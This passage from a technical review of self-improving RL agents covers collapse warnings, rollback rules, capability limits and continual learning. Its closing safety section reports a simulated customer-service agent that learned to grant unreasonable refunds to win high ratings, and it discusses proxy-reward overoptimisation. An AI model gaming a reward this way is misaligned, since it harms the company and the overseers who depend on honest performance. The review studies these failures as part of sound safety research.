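| KL divergence from the reference policy | A sudden rise | Small but harmful changes, and query drift |
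| Critic error on fresh trajectories | Forecasts further from the real outcomes | Situations that the fresh attempts never reach |
| Calibration, or how well confidence matches success | Rising confidence without rising success | Falling skill, if confidence falls with it |

### Rewards that rise while success falls

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld and WebShop with GRPO and added a small reward for improving their predictions of the next observation. On ALFWorld, the predictions became almost perfect while the success rate fell to about zero, so a developer who tracked only the prediction score would have seen steady progress.

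The collapse happened because GRPO divides the differences in reward within a group of attempts by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt fails, they all get the same main reward and differ only slightly in their bonuses. After the division, bonuses of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 have the same effect as rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Removing the division prevented the collapse, but making the bonus ten times smaller did not.

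Wang also tested a warning rule based on how the bonus varied within groups. It flagged three collapses 13 to 73 training steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. Three collapses are too few to show how reliable the rule is. Early warning matters because nothing Wang tried rescued an ALFWorld run after it had collapsed, while withdrawing the bonus when performance was still rising avoided the collapse. In Pu and colleagues' leak-rate experiment, too, the gap between reward and accuracy widened well before accuracy fell.

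A rise in the number of turns per attempt can be another early sign of decline. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that this number rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell. As a rule of thumb, it suggests acting when the number exceeds 1.5 times its usual level, which means more than 18 turns for an agent that normally takes 12. Harder tasks also take more turns, so the comparison should use the same tasks each time.

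### Variety, distance and critic error

The usual measure of variety is entropy,

H = −Σ p(a) · log p(a),

where the sum runs over the possible actions. An agent that chooses evenly between two actions has an entropy of 0.69, and one that chooses the first 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.06. A fall is not always bad, since an agent that has learned where to find cloths should be fairly sure of where to go.

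High entropy can also be misleading. *RAGEN-2* (2026) found that agents' written reasoning stayed varied but stopped depending on the task. The paper tracks this with mutual information,

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X),

where X is the input and Z is the reasoning. If an agent picks one of two plans at random whatever the task, its entropy is 0.69 for every task, but the mutual information is zero because the plan reveals nothing about the task. In the experiments, mutual information fell well before success did, while entropy stayed high. The researchers estimated it by testing how often they could match a piece of reasoning to the input that produced it.

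KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether it has improved. Learning a useful new skill may require a large change, while a small change to one early action can make a whole task fail. A sudden rise in KL divergence therefore doesn't prove decline, but it is a reason to run more tests.

Developers can measure critic error by comparing the old critic's forecasts with the results of new attempts before training the next critic on those attempts. Q-Evolve's forecasts are deliberately optimistic, so the change in error from round to round is more informative than its size. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of learned scoring models, warns that a model's accuracy on a test set may not match its usefulness in training. For example, a critic could predict final outcomes well and still rank two neighbouring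 steps in the wrong order.

### A rise and collapse in code-writing models

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained versions of Qwen-2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters to write programs for coding competitions. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. The plain method, REINFORCE, makes rewarded outputs more likely without clipping the size of the change.

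In a separate 200-step run with one random seed, the 7B model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200, even though the type of task never changed. Lin argues that training first strengthened useful habits and then narrowed the model around patterns that happened to earn rewards.

The scores in this run are very noisy, however. Each score comes from 16 programs written for a single randomly chosen problem, so a model whose ability never changed could score 81% on an easy problem and 0% on a hard one. Lin judges trends by five-step averages, but each average still covers only five problems.

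The same weakness affects a test of whether a collapsed model can recover. Lin continued training for 20 steps from checkpoints (saved versions of the model) taken at steps 50, 100 and 150. The runs ended with scores of 81%, 77% and 0%, but their average scores over the 20 steps hardly differed, at 27%, 31% and 24%. The final scores alone are therefore weak evidence that the last checkpoint was beyond recovery.

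Lin also tested whether a KL penalty could prevent the decline, using three consecutive periods of training, or campaigns, of 50 steps each:

| Penalty | End of campaign 1 | End of campaign 2 | End of campaign 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 75% | 22% |
| Constant, at 0.05 | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| Rising from 0.01 to 0.03 | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Every campaign had reached at least 94% at some point. Lin describes the constant penalty as similar to elastic weight consolidation, which protects weights important for earlier skills, but the experiment applied a KL penalty towards a reference policy. The results may have been poor because the penalty held each campaign close to a model that the previous campaign had already damaged. Lin gives no intervals for this comparison, so it cannot show that penalties worsen the results, but they clearly did not prevent the drops.

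### Early stopping and GRPO

The main experiment used ten campaigns of up to 20 steps, each continuing from the one before. The early-stopping rule found the step with the highest score in one campaign and started the next campaign from that checkpoint. It also set the next campaign's length to that step number plus three, within limits of 8 and 20. The 7B results were:

| Method | Final success | 95% interval | Seeds |
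|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO each nearly doubled the average, although their intervals overlap with plain training's. Early stopping used about 22 hours of GPU time per run, compared with 40. But the untrained model scored 25% on Lin's held-out Python problems, so both methods seem to have reduced the harm from training without improving on the untrained model.

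Combining them had mixed results. Two of the three runs finished 2.7 and 3.7 points above GRPO alone with the same seed. The third scored 33–34% in its eighth and ninth campaigns, then ended the tenth at zero. Keeping the version saved after the ninth campaign would have avoided this. A developer therefore needs a rule for which version to keep as well as a rule for when to stop.

With the 3B model, early stopping raised final success from 4.9% to 8.2%. CARE, a different method, reached 9.5%. After each campaign, it checks the result and decides whether to accept it, reject it or shorten the next campaign. The interval for CARE's gain over plain training was 0.4 to 8.9 points, with five seeds.

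Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint can lead to worse results. In a shorter experiment with the 7B model, continuing from the highest-scoring checkpoint each time gave a final Python score of 0.4%, compared with 24.2% for continuing from the last one. A checkpoint may have scored highly because of an easy problem rather than because it was better than the others.

Other tests suggest the collapse was less complete than the main scores indicate. After ten campaigns, one 7B model solved 0.9% of the Python problems but 22.3% of the C++ problems in another set. After five campaigns of plain training, 7B models averaged 12.3% on one set of held-out Python problems and 41.5% on another. An untrained 32B model scored 37.7% and 34.2% on the same two sets, so the second was not easier for every model. When a score drops suddenly, developers should therefore test the model on a second set of tasks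 before concluding that it has lost a general ability.

### Falling entropy as an early warning

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) repeatedly trained small language models on their own text, tracking both their entropy on a fixed set of 2,000 prompts and their perplexity on real text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next token. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 30 tokens.

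Zhang counted entropy as collapsed when it fell below half its starting value, sometimes using a second measure of internal change when entropy alone was unclear. Perplexity counted as collapsed when it rose to more than five times its best value and stayed there. In five runs on simple children's stories, the entropy warning always came before the perplexity collapse, at a median of round 4 compared with round 6.

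The length of the warning depends on these thresholds. *Silent Collapse* also reports a run with GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters, trained either on generated text alone or with 10% real text added:

| Round | Entropy, generated only | Perplexity, generated only | Entropy, 10% real | Perplexity, 10% real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
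| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

With only generated text, entropy fell in the first two rounds while perplexity was still improving, so the trend gave an early warning. But an alarm set at half the starting entropy would not have gone off until round 4, when perplexity had already doubled. With 10% real text, the same alarm would have been false. Entropy was below half its starting value in rounds 2 and 3, but the model recovered and ended with a slightly better perplexity than at the start.

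Recovery was harder when it started later. In one of the story runs, Zhang took checkpoints from several rounds and trained them briefly on data that was 0.5% real. Perplexity afterwards was 57 for the round 4 checkpoint and 124 for the round 8 checkpoint. Longer training with 10% real data brought both below 39.

Zhang then used entropy to adjust the share of generated data automatically. This prevented collapse in all five runs, with a final perplexity of 11.9. A constant share of 27%, chosen afterwards to match the automatic system's average, did slightly better at 10.9. Entropy was useful as a warning, but using it to adjust the share each round was no better than a suitable fixed share.

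### Confidence that changes without accuracy

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions, without checking whether the answers were right. After five rounds, the model's confidence had changed more than its accuracy, which fell only from 57.3% to 56.7% on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

The original model was far too confident, so before training, the researchers corrected it with a temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. For example, if a model gives one of two options a probability of 96%, a temperature of 2 lowers it to 83%. After five rounds of training, with the temperature unchanged, the model's average confidence was 4.9 points above its accuracy. On the 20% of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

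Much of the fall in the entropy of the model's own answers came from training twice on each answer, which pulled the model towards one particular sample. The rest came from a sampling setting that excluded unlikely tokens. In one run without either, entropy stayed flat.

Several remedies made the model too cautious, and one left it overconfident:

| Training method | Confidence minus accuracy | Ranking of answers |
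|---|---|---|
| Standard | +4.9 points | 0.704 |
| One pass over each answer | −1.7 | 0.727 |
| Reward for higher entropy | 0.0 | 0.715 |
| Two samples per question | −6.9 | 0.742 |
| Focal loss | −13.2 | 0.742 |
| Half reference answers | −19.0 | 0.720 |
| Only the more confident half of answers | +4.6 | 0.725 |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, improved this ranking but made the model seriously underconfident. Mixing in reference answers, a common protection against collapse, had an even larger effect on confidence.

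The last method used one seed, while the others used three. The fairest comparison for it is training on a random half of the answers, which left confidence 0.3 points below accuracy. Choosing answers by confidence therefore seems to have increased overconfidence, although one run is not enough to be sure.

Sumit and colleagues could correct most of these changes without knowing the right answers. After each round, they chose a new temperature that returned the average entropy to that of the corrected starting model. For the model trained on half reference answers, this lowered the calibration error from 0.192 to 0.074. They tested multiple-choice answers from models that received no reward for being right, so the method might not correct an agent's confidence that a long task will succeed.

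### Stopping when progress ends

A loop can also waste computation after it has stopped improving. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) develops a stopping rule for systems that revise their prompts or written skills. After each proposed revision, the rule compares the old and new versions on the same tasks. A task scores +1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if the results match.

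The rule then multiplies its evidence for stopping by

1 + λ(ε − X)

for each task, where X is the task's score, ε is the smallest average gain worth having and λ controls how strongly each result counts. With ε at 0.01 and λ fixed at 0.4, a matching result multiplies the evidence by 1.004, a new failure by 1.404 and a new success by 0.604. If all 100 tasks give matching results in every round, the evidence passes a threshold of 20 in the eighth round. The rule also starts a fresh count each round, so that large early gains do not hide a later standstill. The count with the most evidence shows roughly when progress ended, and the system returns the version from just before that point.

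On SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, the rule stopped after 4 of 40 planned rounds and returned the version from round 1. That version scored 82.4% on new questions, compared with 82.0% for the full run, and the shortened run used 91.6% fewer tokens. Under the rule's assumptions, if worthwhile progress continued, the rule would run for at least 20 rounds on average before a false alarm, though an individual false alarm could come sooner. The rule has not been tested on loops that change a model's weights, where a bad update may be harder to isolate.

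Choosing the number of rounds in advance is difficult. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that models rewarded for their own confidence eventually collapsed in every setting tested. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) found the same decline and stopped each run at its highest validation accuracy. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) tried to predict collapse before training began. Its forecasts ranked runs by risk but were no more accurate than predicting that every run would collapse. The models in these papers had no trusted outside reward, so the results apply only loosely to Q-Evolve.

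### A worked decision procedure

The following procedure combines these findings for an agent with a checkable final reward. No experiment has tested the whole procedure.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Save the policy, critic and data after every round | Judgement, supported by the cost of late recovery in *Silent Collapse* |
| Test every version on the same independent tasks | Experiments in which training reward and real success diverged |
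| Set a tolerated drop before training | Statistics for the sampling error, judgement for the acceptable loss |
| Return to an earlier version after a larger drop | Yin and colleagues' tests on prompts and skills, with mixed results for model weights in Lin's experiments |
| Refresh the data before continuing | Experiments on language models, but not on Q-Evolve |
| Stop if a fresh start also fails | Judgement |

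Suppose a developer sets aside 100 tasks for testing after each round and another 100 for the end. The saved version succeeds on 80 of the first set. Its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 points. The next version's score has a similar error, so if the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 5.7 points. With a tolerated drop of 5 points, an equally good new version would trigger a false alarm about 19% of the time. A tolerance of 12 points lowers this to about 2% per round, or roughly one in six over ten rounds.

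If the new version scores 66%, the developer returns to the saved one. If it scores 70%, the drop is within the tolerance, but the individual results may still show a problem. Suppose 14 tasks changed from success to failure and 4 from failure to success. Because both versions attempted the same tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 4.1 points, so a 10-point drop is unlikely to be chance. The developer should test both versions again on more tasks before deciding. Without pairing the results by task, the developer would need about 500 tasks for a 5-point drop to equal two standard errors.

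Each new version should be compared with the best saved version, because comparing it only with the previous one would let small losses add up. Five drops of 5 points would each pass while success fell from 80% to 55%. The best version's original score may have been lucky, so testing it again gives a fairer reference. If ten versions all have a true success rate of 80%, the highest of their ten scores will be about 86% on average.

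After a rollback, the developer collects new attempts with the restored agent, keeps the expert demonstrations and removes any tasks or trajectories that passed a faulty check. The developer then retrains the critic on the new pool, because its old scores may have caused the decline. Continuing with the same data and settings could cause another decline. If the next round also fails, the developer stops and tests the best saved version once on the second set of 100 tasks. Using that set earlier to choose between versions would make the final score too optimistic as well.

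## Learning tasks the agent cannot yet solve

Restoring a saved version of an agent recovers abilities it already had, but cannot teach it a task that it has failed in every recorded attempt. Staying close to the data hinders learning such a task, because the data contain no successful attempts to reinforce.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts. The probability that sixteen independent attempts include at least one success is

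1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6%. Ten rounds of sixteen attempts raise it only to 15%. The agent would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of one success, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

*Beyond the Capability Boundary* explains why the usual training methods stall when an agent cannot yet solve a task. Imitation requires successful attempts to copy, and there are none. Reinforcement learning changes the probability of each attempt in proportion to R − b, where R is the attempt's reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. If every attempt fails, R equals b and the update is zero. Developers who know the right answer can train the agent to write it at the end of a failed attempt, but this hardly teaches it to search better.

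Q-Evolve gets slightly more training signal because its critic also learns from penalties and from successes on similar tasks, but suppressing failed actions doesn't show which alternatives would work. Its benchmark results hardly test this limit, since expert demonstrations provide successes from the start.

### Recombining recorded steps and finding new ones

A single success can help an agent learn from failed attempts that got partway through the same task. Suppose an agent gets the first half of a task right in one attempt out of 30, and the second half equally rarely. If the two are independent, it completes the task about once in 900 attempts, and 200 attempts have only a 20% chance of containing a success. But about seven of the 200 will get the first half right. If one trajectory, perhaps an expert's, succeeds from the halfway point, the critic can assign that point a high value,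 and training can then reinforce the first half of all seven attempts. Implicit Q-learning can combine parts of different trajectories in this way, which is called stitching, and it reinforces only actions already in the data.

The critic and the policy update cannot learn directly from an action that no trajectory records. Suppose the only cloth is in a locked cabinet and no trajectory shows anyone using a key on it. The agent can become more likely to unlock the cabinet only as a side effect of other training, for instance if it learns to use keys in another room.

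### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gets past this limit or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Most of them measure ability by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c out of n test attempts succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 64 attempts, pass@1 is 3% and pass@8 is 24%.

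*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) argues that training mostly improves reliability. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1, but the original models had higher pass@k once k reached the hundreds. Suppose, for example, that the original model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves 80 of them 60% of the time and never solves the other 20. Pass@1 then rises from 5% to 48%, but pass@100 falls from 99% to 80%. The paper also found that the original models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, did add new ones.

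Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, track which verified solutions a model keeps, gains and loses during training. They find that training can make existing successes more reliable while the model loses access to other correct solutions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested 29 school-level maths problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. When given up to 64 attempts, the original model solved all 29. But it already succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems provide little evidence about tasks far beyond a model's ability.

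ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 method, is the best-known case for the opposing view, that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises the argument that a model can discover new solutions if it trains for long enough on unfamiliar tasks.

The broadest recent test gives this argument little support. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models, including ProRL v2, with the models they were trained from. Each model made eight attempts at physics and maths problems under a limit on output length. Yang divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

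| Part of the gain | What it measures | Average on physics |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing | Answering before the length limit | +1.7 points |
| Reliability | Being right more often after finishing | +2.6 |
| Reach | Solving problems the original model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse | +0.3 |

Reach was at most 2.1 points on all four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and only five held up after further attempts and a closer reading. Much of the finishing gain was also available without training. On problems where training had helped most under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the success rate under that limit was 44% for the original models and 68% for the trained ones. When the original models could write 64,000 tokens, their success rate rose to 80%.

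ProRL v2's entire gain on physics came from finishing more of its attempts. But this result depends on Yang's definition of an unsolved problem, which requires the original model to finish all eight attempts and get them all wrong. If problems with some unfinished attempts also counted, ProRL v2's reach would be 6.7 points. Eight attempts is also a small number, and none of the problems required acting in an environment.

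### Evidence from agents that search

Agents might gain more than models that answer in one go, because they can combine information over several steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model and a search tool. The questions included ones such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent must find the director's name before searching for the nationality. Two versions of the model trained on the same 200 problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating expert trajectories. Each version had 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five searches per attempt.

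| Test questions, 100 of each kind | Original model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved five questions that the original model did not, and failed one that the original model solved. This is the strongest agent-specific evidence for new ability, but it is statistically weak. If each of the six changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. A question that the original model solves 1% of the time also has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. On a single attempt, the trained agent was slightly worse than the original model, at 33.5% against 36.3%.

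The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is clearer. Nine dependent-search questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation, a split that would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Imitation also reduced the variety of searches. In 64 attempts at a question, the original model used an average of 40 different search sequences, the reinforcement-learning agent 46 and the imitation agent 15.

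The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Zhai and colleagues define an agent's boundary as the problems it could solve at least once with unlimited attempts. A language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, so hardly anything is outside the boundary by that definition. They explain that reinforcement learning makes rare but useful strategies more likely. A rise from one success in a million attempts to one in ten would be a new ability for anyone using the agent, even if the model could in principle have produced the solution before.

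### New demonstrations and graded tasks

An expert demonstration shows the agent a solution it has not found itself, and Yue and colleagues' results on distillation suggest that learning from such demonstrations can add ability. Their cost depends on the expert. Imitation can also displace strategies that already worked, as in Zhai and colleagues' experiment, where the agent solved three new dependent-search questions but failed seven it had solved before. Q-Evolve follows imitation with training on the agent's own attempts, which might restore some variety, but Zhai and colleagues did not test that combination.

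Partial help may not be enough for an agent to learn tasks it cannot yet solve. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and tried five ways of supplying each problem's physical setup. This help did not measurably improve the model's results on new problems compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its success rate on a problem rose only after it had produced a correct solution to that problem.

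Graded tasks make a first success easier to find. If a task has three stages and the agent gets each right 10% of the time, it completes all three once in 1,000 attempts on average. If it practises one stage at a time, it has an 81% chance of succeeding at that stage at least once in sixteen attempts. Once it has mastered the first stage, it can move on to the second.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines tasks of graded difficulty with guidance from an expert teacher. It uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds the guidance on problems near or beyond that edge, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for models from three families. Since the teacher supplied some of the new reasoning, the result does not show that ordering tasks by difficulty is enough. Developers also need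 suitable intermediate tasks, and an agent may learn shortcuts on easy tasks that fail on hard ones.

### Synthetic tasks aimed at weaknesses

When a model writes its own practice questions, it tends to write about what it already does well. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that such data could improve an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's strong skills, such as answering questions about money, but worsen weak ones, such as algebra. The paper's method, KITE, aims new questions at the model's weaknesses.

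KITE starts by labelling training questions with the skills they require. A statistical model from educational testing then uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate which skills are missing, and the language model writes questions that target them. To make these questions less predictable, KITE multiplies each possible token's probability by

rankᵅ,

where the most probable token has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and α controls the strength of the effect. With α at 1, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 40%, 40% and 20% after rescaling.

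The model then answers each new question several times, and KITE measures how much the answers disagree in meaning. The score is

−log tr(A²),

where A is a table of the similarities between answers, weighted by how likely the model finds each one and scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal. The score is zero if all the answers mean the same, and about 0.69 if they divide evenly between two unrelated meanings. KITE keeps questions with middling scores, because very low scores suggest that the model has little to learn and very high ones that the question is beyond it.

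An outside model, gpt-5-mini, checks the answers. Each round then trains a fresh copy of the original model on all the data so far, which includes the human-written examples. After five rounds, the average accuracy on four reasoning tests was:

| Model | Before training | Human data only | Ordinary synthetic questions | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
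| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

KITE outperformed human data alone by less than one point for every model. The most important part of the method was targeting weaknesses, without which the Llama-3-8B average fell from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below the untrained model. In a longer test with Llama-3.2-3B, scores kept rising for nine rounds, but the gains shrank.

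Luo and colleagues acknowledge that KITE is partly distillation, because it uses an outside model's answers. KITE deliberately avoids questions far beyond the model's ability, so it extends the boundary gradually and does not directly solve the one-in-1,000 problem. They did not test KITE on agents, whose generated tasks and attempts would also need a data gate.

### Changing the weights to find a success

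*Beyond the Capability Boundary* looks for successes by changing the agent itself. For each difficult question, it attaches a small set of extra weights to the model, known as a LoRA module. It adds random noise to these weights, lets the altered agent make a complete attempt and compares the result with that of the unaltered agent. The estimated direction of change for the weights is the average of

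(ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁰) / σ · ε,

where ε is the random noise, σ is its scale, and ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁰ are the losses with and without it. The update moves the weights in the opposite direction, so noise that lowers the loss shifts them further the same way. This is called zeroth-order optimisation because it needs only the values of the loss, and not its derivatives.

The method's loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of the known correct answer, where p is the probability the model gives each token after its own search. This loss can differ between failed attempts, so comparing them can still indicate a promising direction. For example, an agent that finds a relevant page but answers wrongly might raise p from 1% to 20%, which lowers the loss from 4.6 to 1.6.

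When the altered agent succeeds, its trajectory goes into a pool that the developers use to train the shared agent by imitation. On 50 difficult questions, the search for successes compared with the alternatives as follows:

| Method | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| More attempts by the original agent | 6 |
| Random weight changes without updates | 5 |
| Training on the correct answer after a fixed failed attempt | 7 |
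| Reinforcement learning | 16 |
| Weight perturbation | 23 |

Of the 304 training questions, the original agent solved 67 on its first attempt and the optimised agent solved 164. Given 45 attempts at each question, the original agent solved only 35 of the 97 additional questions. It could probably solve the other 62 rarely or never, but 45 attempts can't reliably distinguish the two, because an agent with a 1% chance of solving a question would fail all 45 attempts 64% of the time.

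These training results do not show whether the agent learned to find the answers. The loss falls as one known answer becomes more probable, so a module could partly memorise that answer. In one example, the loss fell from 4.333 to 0.024, and a loss of 0.024 means a typical probability of about 98% per token.

Results on new questions are better evidence. On GAIA, a test of general research tasks, a 4-billion-parameter agent improved from 19.6% to 28.3% after training on the discovered trajectories. Training only on the original agent's successes gave 20.4%. Over five repetitions, the original agent averaged 19.1% and the trained one 28.6%. Weight perturbation's advantage over reinforcement learning was much smaller than its advantage over the original agent. Reinforcement learning scored 25.2% with one attempt per question, compared with 28.3% for weight perturbation. When a question counted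 as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, the scores were 39.8% and 41.7%.

Weight perturbation searches outside the agent's usual behaviour, but Q-Evolve could add any success it finds to its pool, as it would a demonstration. The search is harder to apply to ALFWorld, which has no written answer whose probability can improve gradually. If every altered agent still earned a reward of zero, the differences in loss would be zero too. Developers would need another measure of progress, and the search could then exploit flaws in that measure.

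### When the tasks themselves change

An agent may also have to learn new tasks after deployment without forgetting the old ones. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, studied this with agents that changed their prompts, memory or code. The weights of the underlying model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, stayed fixed, so the experiment does not test methods that update the weights, such as Q-Evolve.

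The tasks came in blocks of 50, and nobody told the agent when a new block began. ReasoningBank stored lessons from past attempts and retrieved the most similar one. GEPA rewrote a shared section of the prompt. Meta-Harness could edit the prompt, the memory and the program that ran the agent. The table gives each method's change in accuracy by the end, averaged over all the groups of tasks in a stream:

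| What changed between blocks | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: three different databases | +0.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Workflow: whether to ask the user for missing details | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
| Domain: science experiments, software tools, then a database | +2.6 | +6.2 | +1.6 |
| All three in sequence | +2.8 | +5.8 | +0.8 |

These totals don't show how much accuracy the agent lost on one group of tasks while it was learning others. Chen and colleagues measured this loss, along with how much accuracy each group had gained by the end of its own block. GEPA gained the most, 6.2 points on average, and lost the most, 4.3. ReasoningBank gained 3.3 and lost 1.9. Meta-Harness gained 2.2 and lost 2.1, and it seemed stable in two streams largely because its validation test rejected at least half of the proposed edits.

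The workflow stream shows how a new lesson can displace an old one. In the first block, users left out necessary details, and GEPA's agent learned to ask for them in 30% of attempts, up from about 5%. In the second block, users gave all the details, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. After GEPA rewrote the agent's instructions, the agent asked questions in 11% of attempts at the earlier tasks and lost most of its earlier gain of 15.5 points.

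ReasoningBank kept its old lessons but often retrieved the wrong ones. Requests in the two workflow blocks used nearly identical language, so by the end, 52% of attempts at the earlier tasks retrieved a lesson from the later block. It showed no forgetting in the domain stream, where the requests looked very different. GEPA also showed no forgetting there, because it happened to add new sections to its prompt and keep the old ones. It did not do this reliably, and in the longest stream it condensed seven sections of database advice into one.

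If the agent trained its weights, tasks would no longer compete for space in a prompt, but they would still share one set of weights, so learning new tasks could interfere with old ones. Keeping old trajectories in the pool would help the agent remember tasks that still work the same way. If the rules had changed, however, those trajectories would record rewards that the same actions no longer earn. A critic trained on them could then assign high values to outdated behaviour, even though that behaviour was well within the data distribution.

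## What staying close to the data does for safety

Harmful behaviour, like outdated behaviour, can lie well within an agent's data if it once earned a reward. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that kept a memory of past conversations. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, and its safety, which had been stable, suddenly collapsed. This agent's weights stayed fixed, but a critic trained on the same records could have learned the same association, because the records do show a high rating after a refund. The fault is in the rating, which ignores what the refund costs the company.

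In-distribution optimisation makes scores more accurate, but whether the highest-scoring behaviour is acceptable depends on the reward and on who produced the data. Q-Evolve's pool includes the agent's own attempts, so an action can be in-distribution even if nobody has approved it.

### What closeness can prevent

Staying close to the data can still make training safer, most directly by discouraging untested actions. A Q-Evolve update reinforces only actions in the pool, so an agent that has never deleted a file is not directly encouraged to delete one. But if the agent deletes a file during one attempt and still completes the task, the next update may reinforce the deletion. Untested actions can also be safer than recorded ones. For example, an agent may need to learn to ask a person for permission before an irreversible step, which it has never done before.

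Staying close to the data also limits how far an agent can exploit errors in its scores. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues with a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that closely matched it for the original policy's behaviour. As training on the proxy increased the KL divergence from that policy, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly in a parabola. A limit on the divergence can stop training before the fall if developers know roughly where it begins. The limit helps much less when the proxy is already wrong about ordinary behaviour, as when the ratings were wrong about refunds.

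A method that needs fewer practice steps gives the agent fewer chances to do damage during training, but for a widely used agent, the rate of harm after training matters far more. Suppose one step in 10,000 caused real damage. Q-Evolve's 13,000 practice steps on ALFWorld would then cause about one incident, compared with 32 for the online methods' 320,000. If the trained agent then took ten million steps for its users, it would cause about 1,000 incidents at the same rate.

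### A bound on expected harm

The simplest mathematical argument for staying close to the data comes from Jessica Taylor's 2016 work on quantilizers. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of this work, illustrates the problem with the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market even if it causes a crash. Instead of looking for the most profitable action of all, a quantilizer would rank a trusted policy's actions by expected profit and choose at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under that policy.

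Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states the property that limits the risk. If D(a) is the trusted policy's probability for action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Let c(a) be the harm that the action causes, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)c(a).

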